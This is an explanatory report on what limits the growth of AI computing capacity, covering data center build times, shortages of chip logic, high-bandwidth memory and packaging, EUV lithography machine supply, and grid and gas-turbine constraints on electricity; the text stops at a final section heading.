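OpenAI's Stargate project is already building several sites at once. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), construction began at six sites besides Abilene between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Five of them, with a combined 8.1 GW of planned total power, are due for completion in the fourth quarter of 2028. At about three years each, building those five one after another would take about 15 years.

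The same is true of data centers in general. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that nearly 6 GW came online in 2025 and that another 5 GW was under construction in February 2026.

Over two years, though, the lead time matters a great deal. Two years after land clearing, Abilene had half its eventual capacity and Fairwater Wisconsin had none. Most of the capacity running two years from now must therefore be in sites already under construction, expansions of existing sites, or old buildings that are quick to convert. A decision to build a hundred new sites like Abilene would add almost no capacity for the first 16 months.

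After that, the limit would be the supply of workers and equipment that all sites share. Epoch AI estimates that a site like Abilene needs a few thousand construction workers, so building a hundred at once would take several hundred thousand. The sites would also compete for the same chips, transformers and turbines.

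## Which steps in making AI chips limit output?

AI chips require logic dies (which do the calculations), stacks of memory and packaging capacity, and only a handful of companies can supply any of these. Packaging was the scarcest of the three in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the scarcest later in 2025. In 2026, manufacturers report shortages of all three.

### From blank wafer to finished chip

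The B300, the Nvidia chip that fills most of Abilene, starts as a blank silicon disc 300 mm (12 inches) across. TSMC coats the disc with light-sensitive material, projects a pattern onto it, then etches material away or adds more. It repeats this layer by layer until the transistors and their wiring are complete. TSMC makes the B300 with a process from its 5-nanometer (nm) family. Smaller numbers mark newer generations of technology and don't measure the size of any part.

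TSMC makes about 90% of the world's wafers at 5 nm and below. One wafer yields dozens of usable AI dies, the pieces cut from it. Epoch AI assumes that 50 to 85% of dies on the newest processes pass testing. AI dies are very large, so each is more likely than a smaller die to contain a flaw and fail.

Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They make memory dies on their own wafers, stack the dies, and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. SK hynix has almost half the market, according to a Nomura estimate in Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). A B300 carries 288 gigabytes (GB) of this memory, compared with 80 GB on an H100.

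TSMC's CoWoS process then places the calculating dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer with denser wiring than ordinary packaging can provide. Failures at this stage are expensive because the dies and all the memory in a bad package are usually lost. Epoch AI estimates a success rate of 95 to 99% for the version of CoWoS that most older chips use, and somewhat lower for the more complex version in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300.

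If Nvidia sells a B300 on December 31, Epoch AI estimates that TSMC finished the logic wafer about ten weeks earlier, around October 22. Testing and cutting the wafer took one to four weeks, and then packaging, final assembly and more tests took about eight. The memory therefore had to be ready by early November, though we can't tell from this how long it took to make. An earlier Epoch AI analysis puts logic fabrication about 16 weeks before shipment, in early September.

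Including the usual three months between sale and use, chips from a wafer in the fab today will be in use about seven months from now, even if there are no shortages along the way.

### Why the scarcest part sets the total

A finished chip needs all three inputs in fixed amounts, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another. The number of working chips is

chips = y × min(L, M, P)

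where L is the number of chips for which there are enough good calculating dies, M is the number for which there is enough memory, P is the number that the packaging lines can handle, and y is the fraction of packages that work.

Suppose there are enough dies for 5 million chips, enough memory for 2.5 million and enough packaging capacity for 3 million, and that 96% of packaged chips work. Memory then limits output to 2.4 million working chips, so doubling the supply of dies would add nothing. Raising the memory supply by a fifth would lift output to 2.88 million. Beyond that, more memory would help only if packaging capacity also grew.

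Designers can loosen this limit a little by putting less memory on each chip, but they have been adding more. A B300 carries about 115 GB of memory per H100e, over 40% more than an H100. The extra memory helps with inference, but it means a given supply of memory supports less computing capacity than it would with H100s.

### How much of each supply AI chips use

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and of its HBM by value in 2025. They used only about 12% of the leading-edge (3 to 5 nm) logic wafers.

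Epoch AI calculates these shares from its estimates of how many chips each company sold, plus the unsold chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It uses the size and design of each chip to work out how many wafers and how much memory they all required, allowing for failures, then divides each result by an estimate of total supply.

Epoch AI's supply estimates are less direct. For logic, it works backward from TSMC's revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3 nm wafers, which at $20,000 each comes to 400,000 wafers. Dividing by TSMC's 90% share of the market gives about 445,000 worldwide. For HBM, Epoch AI uses Micron's figures for the total market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes year-end figures from trade reports and assumes steady growth in between.

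Epoch AI has since published slightly different shares. The table's later supply figures for logic and packaging come from adding up Epoch's quarterly wafer estimates and dividing Nvidia's packaging wafers by Nvidia's share.

| | Earlier share | Earlier supply | Later share | Later supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Over 90% | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | 87% | About 645,000 wafers |
| HBM | Over 90% | $31.6 billion | 90% | $35 billion |
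| Leading-edge logic | 12% | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | 10% | 3.8 million wafers |

The two analyses differ mainly in which months they count as "2025". The earlier one compared the chips companies produced in 2025 with the supply those chips drew on. For logic, that meant wafers from September 2024 to August 2025, when TSMC was making fewer. The later analysis looks at the parts companies used during calendar 2025. The larger supply of wafers in that period alone would lower the 12% figure for logic to about 10.5%.

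Epoch AI also changed how it treats unsold chips. The later version includes, for example, about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia still held at the end of 2025 and probably meant to sell in China. Making those chips used memory and packaging, but they added no working computing power that year.

Outside estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. JPMorgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, while Epoch AI estimated 187,000. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, compared with Epoch AI's 69%. The estimates differ more for Google's chips in 2025, at 96,000 packaging wafers from JPMorgan and 81,000 from Epoch AI. All of these differences are far smaller than the gap between 10% and 90%.

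The percentages don't all measure the same thing. For packaging, the total is what TSMC's lines could handle, so a share near 100% means the lines were nearly full. For HBM and logic, the total is what manufacturers sold. A 90% share of HBM means other customers bought very little, which could happen even if the factories had room to make more. What suppliers and buyers have done since is better evidence of a memory shortage.

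### How the limit moved from packaging to memory

The combined share of the four designers shows packaging loosening and memory tightening within a year.

| Quarter | Packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Epoch AI warns that quarterly figures are less certain than annual ones, and the two peaks, 99% for packaging and 97% for HBM, are among the least certain. The overall trend is more certain because its causes are known.

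TSMC relieved the packaging shortage by building more lines, which raised its capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 66,000 at the end of 2025. The designers could then finish more chips, so they needed more memory, and each new chip also used more memory than the last. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and that about $20 billion of the increase was spent on high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

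Some of the memory for this expansion came from China's share. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US export controls cut off that trade. HBM purchases by buyers other than the four designers then fell from about $2.65 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024 to $940 million in the next quarter. US designers can't repeat this gain, because by the end of 2025 almost nobody else was buying HBM.

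Logic wafers were also in tight supply in these years because TSMC's fabs were busy. But phones, PCs and network equipment used most of them, so an AI chip designer that needed more could bid for wafers that would otherwise go to those products. Designers could get little extra HBM or packaging this way, because few buyers outside AI used them.

### What the manufacturers report in 2026

Packaging is in short supply, and the earlier shortage may never have ended. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held on July 16, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that packaging capacity "is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth." He welcomed a competing method from Intel, since customers who package elsewhere can still buy TSMC's wafers. TSMC is probably not exaggerating the shortage if it is glad to see customers use a rival's service.

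The market research firm TrendForce was more optimistic in June. According to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026), it expected TSMC's packaging capacity to reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, about twice the figure for the end of 2025, and the shortfall to narrow from 20% of demand to 10%. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), TSMC's chief financial officer said in October that demand for CoWoS remained strong and the company would work with customers to ensure enough capacity, but he didn't say that the shortage was over.

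Memory looks like a tighter limit on output. SK hynix says customers want twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it can deliver, according to Mediafax. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company told investors on October 28 that its HBM and ordinary memory were "effectively sold out" through 2029. SK hynix (2026) expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Micron has far more orders than it can fill, according to a Reuters report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Micron posts record earnings, signals upside for Samsung, SK hynix* (2026).

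Suppliers like to tell investors that demand is endless, and customers who fear a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. Wei made the same point about TSMC's own customers, saying that he believes each of them but "all the truth together is not a truth." The claim about 2029 also includes volumes that SK hynix is still negotiating, and signed long-term contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

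Prices are stronger evidence of a shortage. Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) reports that Micron kept 87% of its revenue after production costs in the quarter that ended on September 3. Buyers don't usually pay several times the production cost of a part they could get elsewhere. The shortage today is therefore real, but how long it will last is much less certain.

Samsung might ease the shortage. In June 2026 Nvidia approved three suppliers of HBM4, the newest generation of the memory, for its next chips, called Rubin. Early estimates in TechSoda give SK hynix 60 to 70% of Nvidia's HBM4 orders for Rubin and Samsung 20 to 30%. TechSoda argues that Nvidia's approval now limits supply more than factory capacity does. Approval affects which company gets the business, and it can let Nvidia use capacity it couldn't use before. But SK hynix has had approval all along and still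 can't meet its orders, so factory capacity must matter a great deal too.

The supply of logic wafers has tightened as well. Blackwell chips use the 5 nm family, but Google's and AMD's newest chips in the 2025 data already used 3 nm, and Rubin will too. When an analyst asked in July whether demand for 3 nm and newer wafers was 30 to 50% above supply, Wei declined to give a number but called the difference "a very big gap". TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm tools to 3 nm, which increases capacity for the newer chips but reduces it for those made on the older process.

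Shortages of smaller items can also limit output. Wei said in July that TSMC was short of machines that test finished chips, and that the simple chips that manage power in AI data centers were scarce too.

### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

AI chip designers can afford to pay much more for wafers than they do now. Logic accounted for $7 billion of the $52 billion that the four designers spent on components in 2025, so doubling the price of every wafer would have raised their total component cost by only about 13%. The finished chips sell for several times what their components cost. A phone maker with thinner margins would find the same increase in wafer prices much harder to absorb.

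But TSMC doesn't auction its wafers to the highest bidder. Wei said that the company avoids sudden large price rises because its customers couldn't survive them, and that it works with them to balance wafers between AI chips and ordinary processors. Many of those processors go into AI data centers, and AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks have raised demand for them. Shifting too many wafers to AI chips could therefore leave those chips without the processors they need.

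If TSMC let the AI designers double their share of leading-edge wafers from 10% to 20%, there would be enough logic for twice as many AI chips. Everyone else's share would fall from 90% to 80%, cutting their supply by about 11%, which would hurt phone and PC makers but not ruin them.

The extra dies would mostly go into storage, because the other two inputs would allow only a small increase in chip output. The table shows how much AI chip output could have grown in 2025 if the four designers had taken the entire supply of each input.

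| Component | AI share in 2025 | Maximum increase in AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 10% | 900% |
| Packaging | 87% | 15% |
| HBM | 90% | 11% |

Memory would have capped the increase at 11% for the whole year. In the last quarter, the four designers already used 97% of the available HBM, so the cap would have been 3%. Both figures overstate the possible increase, because some of the remaining HBM and packaging went to AI chips from companies that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Huawei, Meta and Microsoft. Diverting those supplies would not have raised the world's total output of AI chips.

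Doubling AI chip output with the same designs would take about 1.8 times as much HBM as memory makers sold in 2025 (2 × 90%) and about 1.74 times as much TSMC packaging capacity (2 × 87%). If TrendForce is right about TSMC's new packaging lines, it may well pass that capacity by the end of 2026. Chipmakers can use the spare logic capacity to make more AI chips only if memory supply grows as fast.

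That slack is also shrinking. Chipmakers produced about 3.8 million leading-edge wafers in 2025, of which 1.4 million were 3 nm. If AI chips had used the same number of wafers that year but all at 3 nm, they would have taken about 27% of the 3 nm supply. Doubling that share would have required more than a third of the wafers that went to other 3 nm customers, including Apple, which probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than the four AI designers combined.

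TSMC's sales by use support the same conclusion. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, which covers AI chips, ordinary processors and network chips, brought in 68% of its revenue and phones 21%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). Moving half of the phone revenue to computing would raise computing revenue by about 15%. Computing hasn't entirely displaced phones, though. TSMC's sales to phone makers rose 10% that quarter after falling 4% in the one before.

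Memory makers can also produce more HBM by diverting production from ordinary DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, because HBM is made of stacked DRAM. They already seem to favor data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that Micron's unit for PCs and other consumer devices was its only one to ship less memory that quarter. But the same shortage has made ordinary memory so profitable that Micron, at an 88% margin, has little financial reason to give up more of it for HBM. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory. Diversion can therefore raise HBM output for a while, but a large increase requires more factory space, and Micron doesn't expect most of its additional space until late 2028 or later.

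## How long does it take to add chip factories?

A new fab usually takes three to five years to reach full production, about twice as long as a gigawatt data center takes to build. Suppliers can add some output sooner by putting more machines into their existing fabs. But every fab that makes the most advanced chips needs EUV machines from ASML, and ASML expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028.

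### From bare site to full production

In April 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. SemiWiki quotes him as saying there are "no shortcuts".

Building a chip factory starts with a site that has enough electricity and water. Crews put up the building and fit out its clean room, a hall where filters remove nearly all the dust, because a speck can ruin the pattern on a chip. Engineers then install the machines and connect them to power, gases and chemicals. An EUV machine travels from the Netherlands in pieces on many planes, and reassembling and testing it takes months, according to *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis.

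Engineers then qualify the fab by running test wafers until the chips perform as designed and the customer accepts them. The fab can then start selling chips, but at first many of the chips it makes don't work. A fab that processes 10,000 wafers a month, with room for 60 AI dies on each, would make 240,000 working dies a month at a yield of 40%, and 480,000 at 80% with the same machines. Engineers raise the yield by tracing defects to particular steps and correcting them one by one.

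TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started commercial production more than three years later, in the fourth quarter of 2024, Focus Taiwan reports. The stages after construction are slow too. By October 15, 2026, TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona fab and was installing machines, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, but volume production won't start until the third quarter of 2027.

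TSMC is sometimes much faster at sites it already runs. In October 2026, Wei said TSMC would add another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) puts the start of production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after his announcement. TSMC already makes 3 nm chips in Tainan, so it has trained staff and a working process there, and it may have begun some construction before Wei spoke.

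Memory plants take about as long. Micron was still planning its $9.6 billion HBM plant in Hiroshima, Japan, in March 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) reports that it will produce nothing before 2028. That is at least 21 months from plan to first output. Chee's *Memory Makers Only Expect To Meet 60% Of Demand By End 2027* (2026) reports that SK hynix expects to finish a new plant in Yongin, South Korea, in February 2027. The company has worked hard to speed it up and is three months ahead of schedule.

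Elon Musk thinks he can move faster at Terafab, the chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX are planning. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that he is aiming for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits the schedule is very uncertain. That would be fast even for an experienced chipmaker, and Terafab has never made a chip, so a forecast of chip supply in 2028 shouldn't include its output.

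### Three ways to add capacity

Instead of waiting for a new fab, a chipmaker can put more machines into an existing clean room if it has space. New ASML machines take more than a year to arrive after an order, according to *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026). Upgrading the machines already there is faster. An upgrade to ASML's main EUV model raises its speed from the original 195 wafers an hour to 230, an 18% increase. The fab's total output will rise by less than that if other machines can't keep up.

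Packaging plants are easier to build than fabs because the work is less delicate. SK hynix planned to start building a $13 billion HBM packaging and testing plant in Cheongju, South Korea, in April 2026 and finish it at the end of 2027. TSMC's packaging capacity rose by about 70% in 2025.

| Way to expand | Lead time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More or faster machines in an existing clean room | Over a year for a new EUV machine, less for an upgrade | TSMC's conversion of 5 nm tools to 3 nm |
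| Packaging plant | About 20 months | SK hynix in Cheongju, April 2026 to end of 2027 |
| New fab | 3 to 5 years, sometimes less at an established site | TSMC's first Arizona fab, 2021 to late 2024 |

Over the next two years, most additional chips will come from existing fabs and from fabs already under construction. TSMC alone is working on nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants, 13 of them in Taiwan, and expects its capacity for 2 nm chips to more than double in 2027. A fab that a company decides to build today will mostly affect supply in 2029 and later.

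### Why EUV machines are hard to make

Lithography prints a chip's pattern on the wafer using a mask that works like a stencil. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, while the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light for their finest work.

The machine produces EUV light by hitting each droplet of molten tin with several laser pulses. Patel says about 18 mirrors, coated with many extremely thin layers, then guide the light to the mask and the wafer. The mask and wafer move in opposite directions, accelerating at nine times the force of gravity, and each layer of the pattern must line up with the one below to within about 3 nm.

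Chipmakers can do some of this work with DUV machines by splitting a fine pattern into several coarser exposures. The Chinese company SMIC has made 7 nm chips this way because export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines. But DUV is a poor substitute because it takes many more steps. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* says a 7 nm chip needs up to 34 patterning steps with DUV, compared with nine with EUV.

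ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025. All but a few were the standard "low-NA" type that TSMC uses for AI chips. The rest were a newer type that prints finer patterns and costs about $400 million. In July 2026, ASML (2026) announced plans for the standard type that imply the output below. The 2025 figure is from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

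| Year | Standard EUV machines |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 |
| 2026 | About 65 |
| 2027 | About 85 |
| 2028 | About 110, if ASML goes ahead |

ASML is on schedule so far, with 17 EUV machines sold in the third quarter of 2026. It ended 2025 with a €38.8 billion order backlog across all its products, more than its 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. In October ASML said that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to make more than 110 machines in 2028. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) puts the possible increase at perhaps a dozen machines.

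A dozen machines is not many given how badly ASML's customers need them. Each one takes months to assemble, and one missing component can hold up the whole machine (Jacobs, 2026, *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*). Skilled engineers are also scarce in the Netherlands. ASML is building a second campus there, but the first phase won't be ready until 2029.

ASML's suppliers would have to expand as well. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. Patel thinks Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on the mirrors, all highly specialized, and hasn't tried to expand much. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that Zeiss and the other suppliers were not holding ASML back. He has a reason to reassure investors, but ASML is also trying to shorten the time each machine spends in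 its clean rooms, which suggests its own assembly space is a limit.

Outsiders have underestimated ASML before. In March 2026 Patel expected it to make 80 EUV machines in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. Four months later ASML was considering 110 for 2028.

### How many machines a gigawatt of chips needs

Patel estimates that it takes about three and a half EUV machines, working for a year, to make the chips for a gigawatt data center full of Nvidia's Rubin chips. He counts about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies roughly five passes for each memory wafer.

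He then assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

passes per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

machines per GW = 2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4

The speed is the most doubtful of these assumptions. At ASML's top rating of 230 wafers an hour, the same calculation gives only 1.1 machines. Machines in real fabs run slower than their rating, because some layers need more light than the rating assumes and many machines are older. The true number of machines is probably between 1 and 3.5.

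These machines keep working for many years, so the size of the fleet matters more than one year's shipments. Patel estimates the fleet at 250 to 300 machines in early 2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, a fleet that size could make enough chips for 71 to 86 GW a year if it made only AI chips. He expected the United States to add about 20 GW of AI data centers in 2026, roughly a quarter of that amount.

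AI chip production can therefore grow about fourfold by taking EUV capacity away from phones, PCs and everything else. After that, it can only grow as fast as the fleet of EUV machines, plus whatever chipmakers gain from faster machines and better chip designs. If ASML meets its plans, the fleet will grow about 25% a year through 2028. If the AI capacity added each year, in gigawatts, keeps doubling, making the chips would require the entire fleet in about three years, or 2029. If each gigawatt requires only 1.1 machines, this would happen around 2031. Counting data centers outside the United States would make both dates somewhat earlier.

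Patel expects EUV machines to become the tightest limit on AI chips in 2028 or 2029. That seems about right if his figure for the machines' speed is correct, but a few years too early if it isn't. TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it didn't expect a lack of equipment to hold back its expansion.

### Why suppliers expand cautiously

EUV machines are cheap compared with the data centers they make possible. ASML's EUV revenue in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $270 million per machine, so the three and a half needed for a gigawatt cost a little under $1 billion. Patel puts the cost of a gigawatt data center at about $50 billion. It seems strange that anyone would let a shortage of EUV machines hold up data centers.

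But the suppliers don't earn most of the profits from AI, and they would bear much of the loss if demand fell. A fab can operate for decades and is expensive even when idle. Its owner has to guess demand three to five years ahead, even though few customers can say what they'll need in two years.

Patel argues that this caution builds up along the supply chain, because each company plans for a bit less demand than its customers predict. If an AI developer expects to need 100 units and each of three suppliers in a row plans for 80% of its customer's figure, the last one plans for 51. He thinks most suppliers underestimate how big AI will be. He may be right, but they have also seen customers' forecasts collapse before.

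This problem is worst for memory makers. In early 2023, after demand froze and prices crashed, Micron announced that it would cut its workforce by 15%, according to Knight's *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027*. Three years later, it couldn't make nearly enough memory to meet demand. A company that had built a large new fab in 2022 would have had a terrible year but, if it survived, would then have made very large profits.

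SK hynix could afford to invest more. Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, reports that it made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in all of 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders. Much of that payout comes from one-off investment gains, but the company could have spent those on fabs too. Investors are also nervous. Even after rising strongly on the day of those results, SK hynix's shares were down just over half from their mid-year peak.

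TSMC tries to check whether the demand is real. Wei said in October that TSMC had sent teams to the United States to see how far along its customers' customers were with their data centers and whether they had enough power. The teams came back reassured. TSMC usually stops adding much capacity for a given generation of chips once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nm.

Customers can also take on some of the risk. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that major customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the EUV machines for them. ASML now demands large down payments, which its chief financial officer called "enough to hurt" if a buyer later cancels. These arrangements make it much safer to start a new plant. But they don't add any EUV machines for 2027, so a memory maker that gets one with a customer's money may just be taking it from another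 chipmaker.

### How long the shortages may last

Chey Tae-won, who chairs SK hynix's parent company, said in March 2026 that the industry was more than 20% short of wafers and would take four to five years to secure more. In July, SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said that 2027 would be the worst year ever for memory supply and that demand would exceed supply even beyond 2030. *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* (Wang, 2026) reported on October 30 that both companies still expected years of shortages despite higher spending. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) forecast that the supply of advanced logic chips would stay tight until about 2029.

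Others expect the memory shortage to end sooner. The research firm Counterpoint thinks supply and demand will return to normal in 2028, even though it found in April that memory makers planned to increase production by only 7.5%, less than the 12% needed to end the shortage. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported in July that investors were already worried about an oversupply. The timing is plausible because Micron's Hiroshima plant and a fifth Samsung fab at Pyeongtaek could both open in 2028.

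The opening dates are much easier to predict than demand. If AI companies keep increasing their spending, they will probably buy everything these plants can make. If they cut back, the same plants could produce a glut within months. A forecast of shortages until 2030 therefore depends mostly on the AI boom continuing.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judges that chip production is unlikely to stop the current growth in AI training before 2030. This is consistent with the current chip shortage. Customers want more chips than suppliers can make, but throughout the shortage suppliers have still made far more each year than the year before.

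The largest training run also needs only a small part of the world's chips. Colossus 2 has about 4% of the installed stock. If the largest machine keeps growing 3.3x a year, it will have about 53 million H100e in late 2029, more than the world has today. But if the world's stock grows 2.5x a year, it will reach about 625 million H100e by then, and the largest machine would need less than a tenth of it.

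Even if chip output stopped growing now, the world's stock of AI chips would reach about 150 million H100e in three years. That would be enough to keep the size of the largest AI supercomputer on its current trend, but one company would need about a third of the world's AI computing capacity for a single machine.

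## Can enough electricity be connected in time?

Getting electricity already delays individual sites by months. It could limit the world's total AI capacity by about 2028 if chip output keeps growing at today's pace, because large gas turbines ordered now may not arrive until 2030 or later.

### Why national capacity is not enough

An AI supercomputer needs all its electricity in one place, at every hour of the day. Engineers call a supply "firm" if it is available whenever the customer needs it. Losing part of the supply can stop a whole training run, and the chips lose value just as fast while they sit idle.

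The amounts look manageable on a national scale. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that US AI data centers would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty GW is about 5% of average US generation and 2.5% of China's, though it would be 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. According to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), data centers of all kinds use around 1.5% of the world's electricity, but their demand is concentrated in a few places.

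That concentration is the problem, because a gigawatt site needs high-voltage lines with spare capacity, a substation, and power stations that can still supply it on the hottest afternoon of the year. A surplus three states away doesn't help if the nearest line is full. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) finds regional bottlenecks in US grid data, not a national shortage. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* similarly argues that the country has enough energy but can't connect new sites fast enough.

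### The queue for the grid

To connect a large site, a developer applies to the grid operator, which studies whether the lines and power stations can handle the extra load. The local utility then builds any upgrades the site needs, and the operator approves switching the site on. Each new application can change the study results for other sites nearby, so a long queue delays everyone in it.

The queue of large projects waiting to connect to the Texas grid is now more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, had more than 225 GW in its queue in December 2025 (ERCOT, 2025) and 474 GW by August 2026, about 90% of it for data centers. The record demand is 91 GW, set on July 22, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026).

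Most of these projects will never be built. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) notes that a state law, Senate Bill 6, now requires developers to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. This suggests that many were applying for several sites and planning to build on one. The law also requires them to prove that they control the land and to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need.

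Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large projects also had to put down a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt by July 24 to enter ERCOT's first group study, known as Batch Zero. For a 1 GW site that is $50 million, or roughly 0.1% of what the site would cost, which may deter speculators but won't deter a company like OpenAI.

In September ERCOT sorted the projects by how likely they were to go ahead, and National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the results.

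| ERCOT's category | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Base load (top tier, conditional) | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load (second tier) | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The total is slightly higher than August's 474 GW. ERCOT excluded about three-fifths of it, but the top tier alone, the projects ERCOT takes most seriously, still equals 73% of the record peak demand. Texas would need a lot of new generation to serve even those projects.

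New transmission lines take even longer. IFP, a Washington think tank, says transmission line permits and grid connections for new power plants both face ten-year delays. A site that depends on a long new line therefore won't open in the next two years. The sites that open by then will mostly be near a line with spare capacity or have their own power plant.

### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

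A gas turbine burns natural gas in compressed air, and the hot exhaust spins a shaft that drives a generator. Turbines suit data centers because they can run all day, the fuel is relatively cheap, and a gas plant is fairly quick to build once the equipment arrives.

Gas power equipment is now very hard to get. GE Vernova, one of the main turbine makers, had 62 GW under contract at the end of September 2025 (GE Vernova, 2025). A year later it reported 122 GW and expected at least 130 GW by the end of 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026). These figures include slot reservations, which hold a place in the factory's schedule for customers that haven't yet placed a full order.

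GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said in December that the company was selling gas turbine production slots for 2030 and 2031 and already had several buyers for 2032, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. He expects the company to be effectively sold out through 2032 by the end of 2027. GE Vernova plans to raise its output to 30 GW a year by 2030, but even at that rate, the 122 GW already under contract would take about four years to make.

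Large orders placed early don't arrive quickly either. GE Vernova has a contract for nearly 8 GW of equipment at a single site in Ohio for the Japanese investor SoftBank, one of OpenAI's partners in Stargate. GE Vernova has already collected more than half the contract's value, but shipments won't rise much until 2028 and 2029.

Developers can also use smaller machines. A piston engine running on gas usually supplies between a few megawatts and about 20. A large site needs dozens, but a developer can start with a few and add more. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. *The Rise of AI*, a report from the National Center for Energy Analytics, forecasts that gas turbines and engines of various sizes will meet most new AI demand over the next two to five years, and that new nuclear plants and long transmission lines will be feasible in five to ten.

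| Source of power | Wait |
|---|---|
| Mobile gas generators | A few months, at Colossus 1 |
| Gas turbines and engines in general | 2 to 5 years |
| New large turbine from GE Vernova | Until about 2030 to 2032 |
| New nuclear plant or long transmission line | 5 to 10 years |

TrendForce counts about 56 GW of on-site generation planned for US data centers in 2024 and 2025, including more than 20 GW in Texas. GE Vernova would need nearly two years to make that much generating equipment at its planned 2030 rate, so many of these plants will probably be late or never be built.

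TrendForce also notes that most large campuses can't leave the grid completely, because they rely on it for backup and to keep the frequency steady. A site that runs entirely on its own power needs spare generators instead. If three 400 MW turbines supply 1.2 GW, the owner needs a fourth to maintain that supply when one breaks down, which is a third more turbines. Some companies accept this, and Kern mentions a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without any grid connection.

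### How Colossus 1 started on gas

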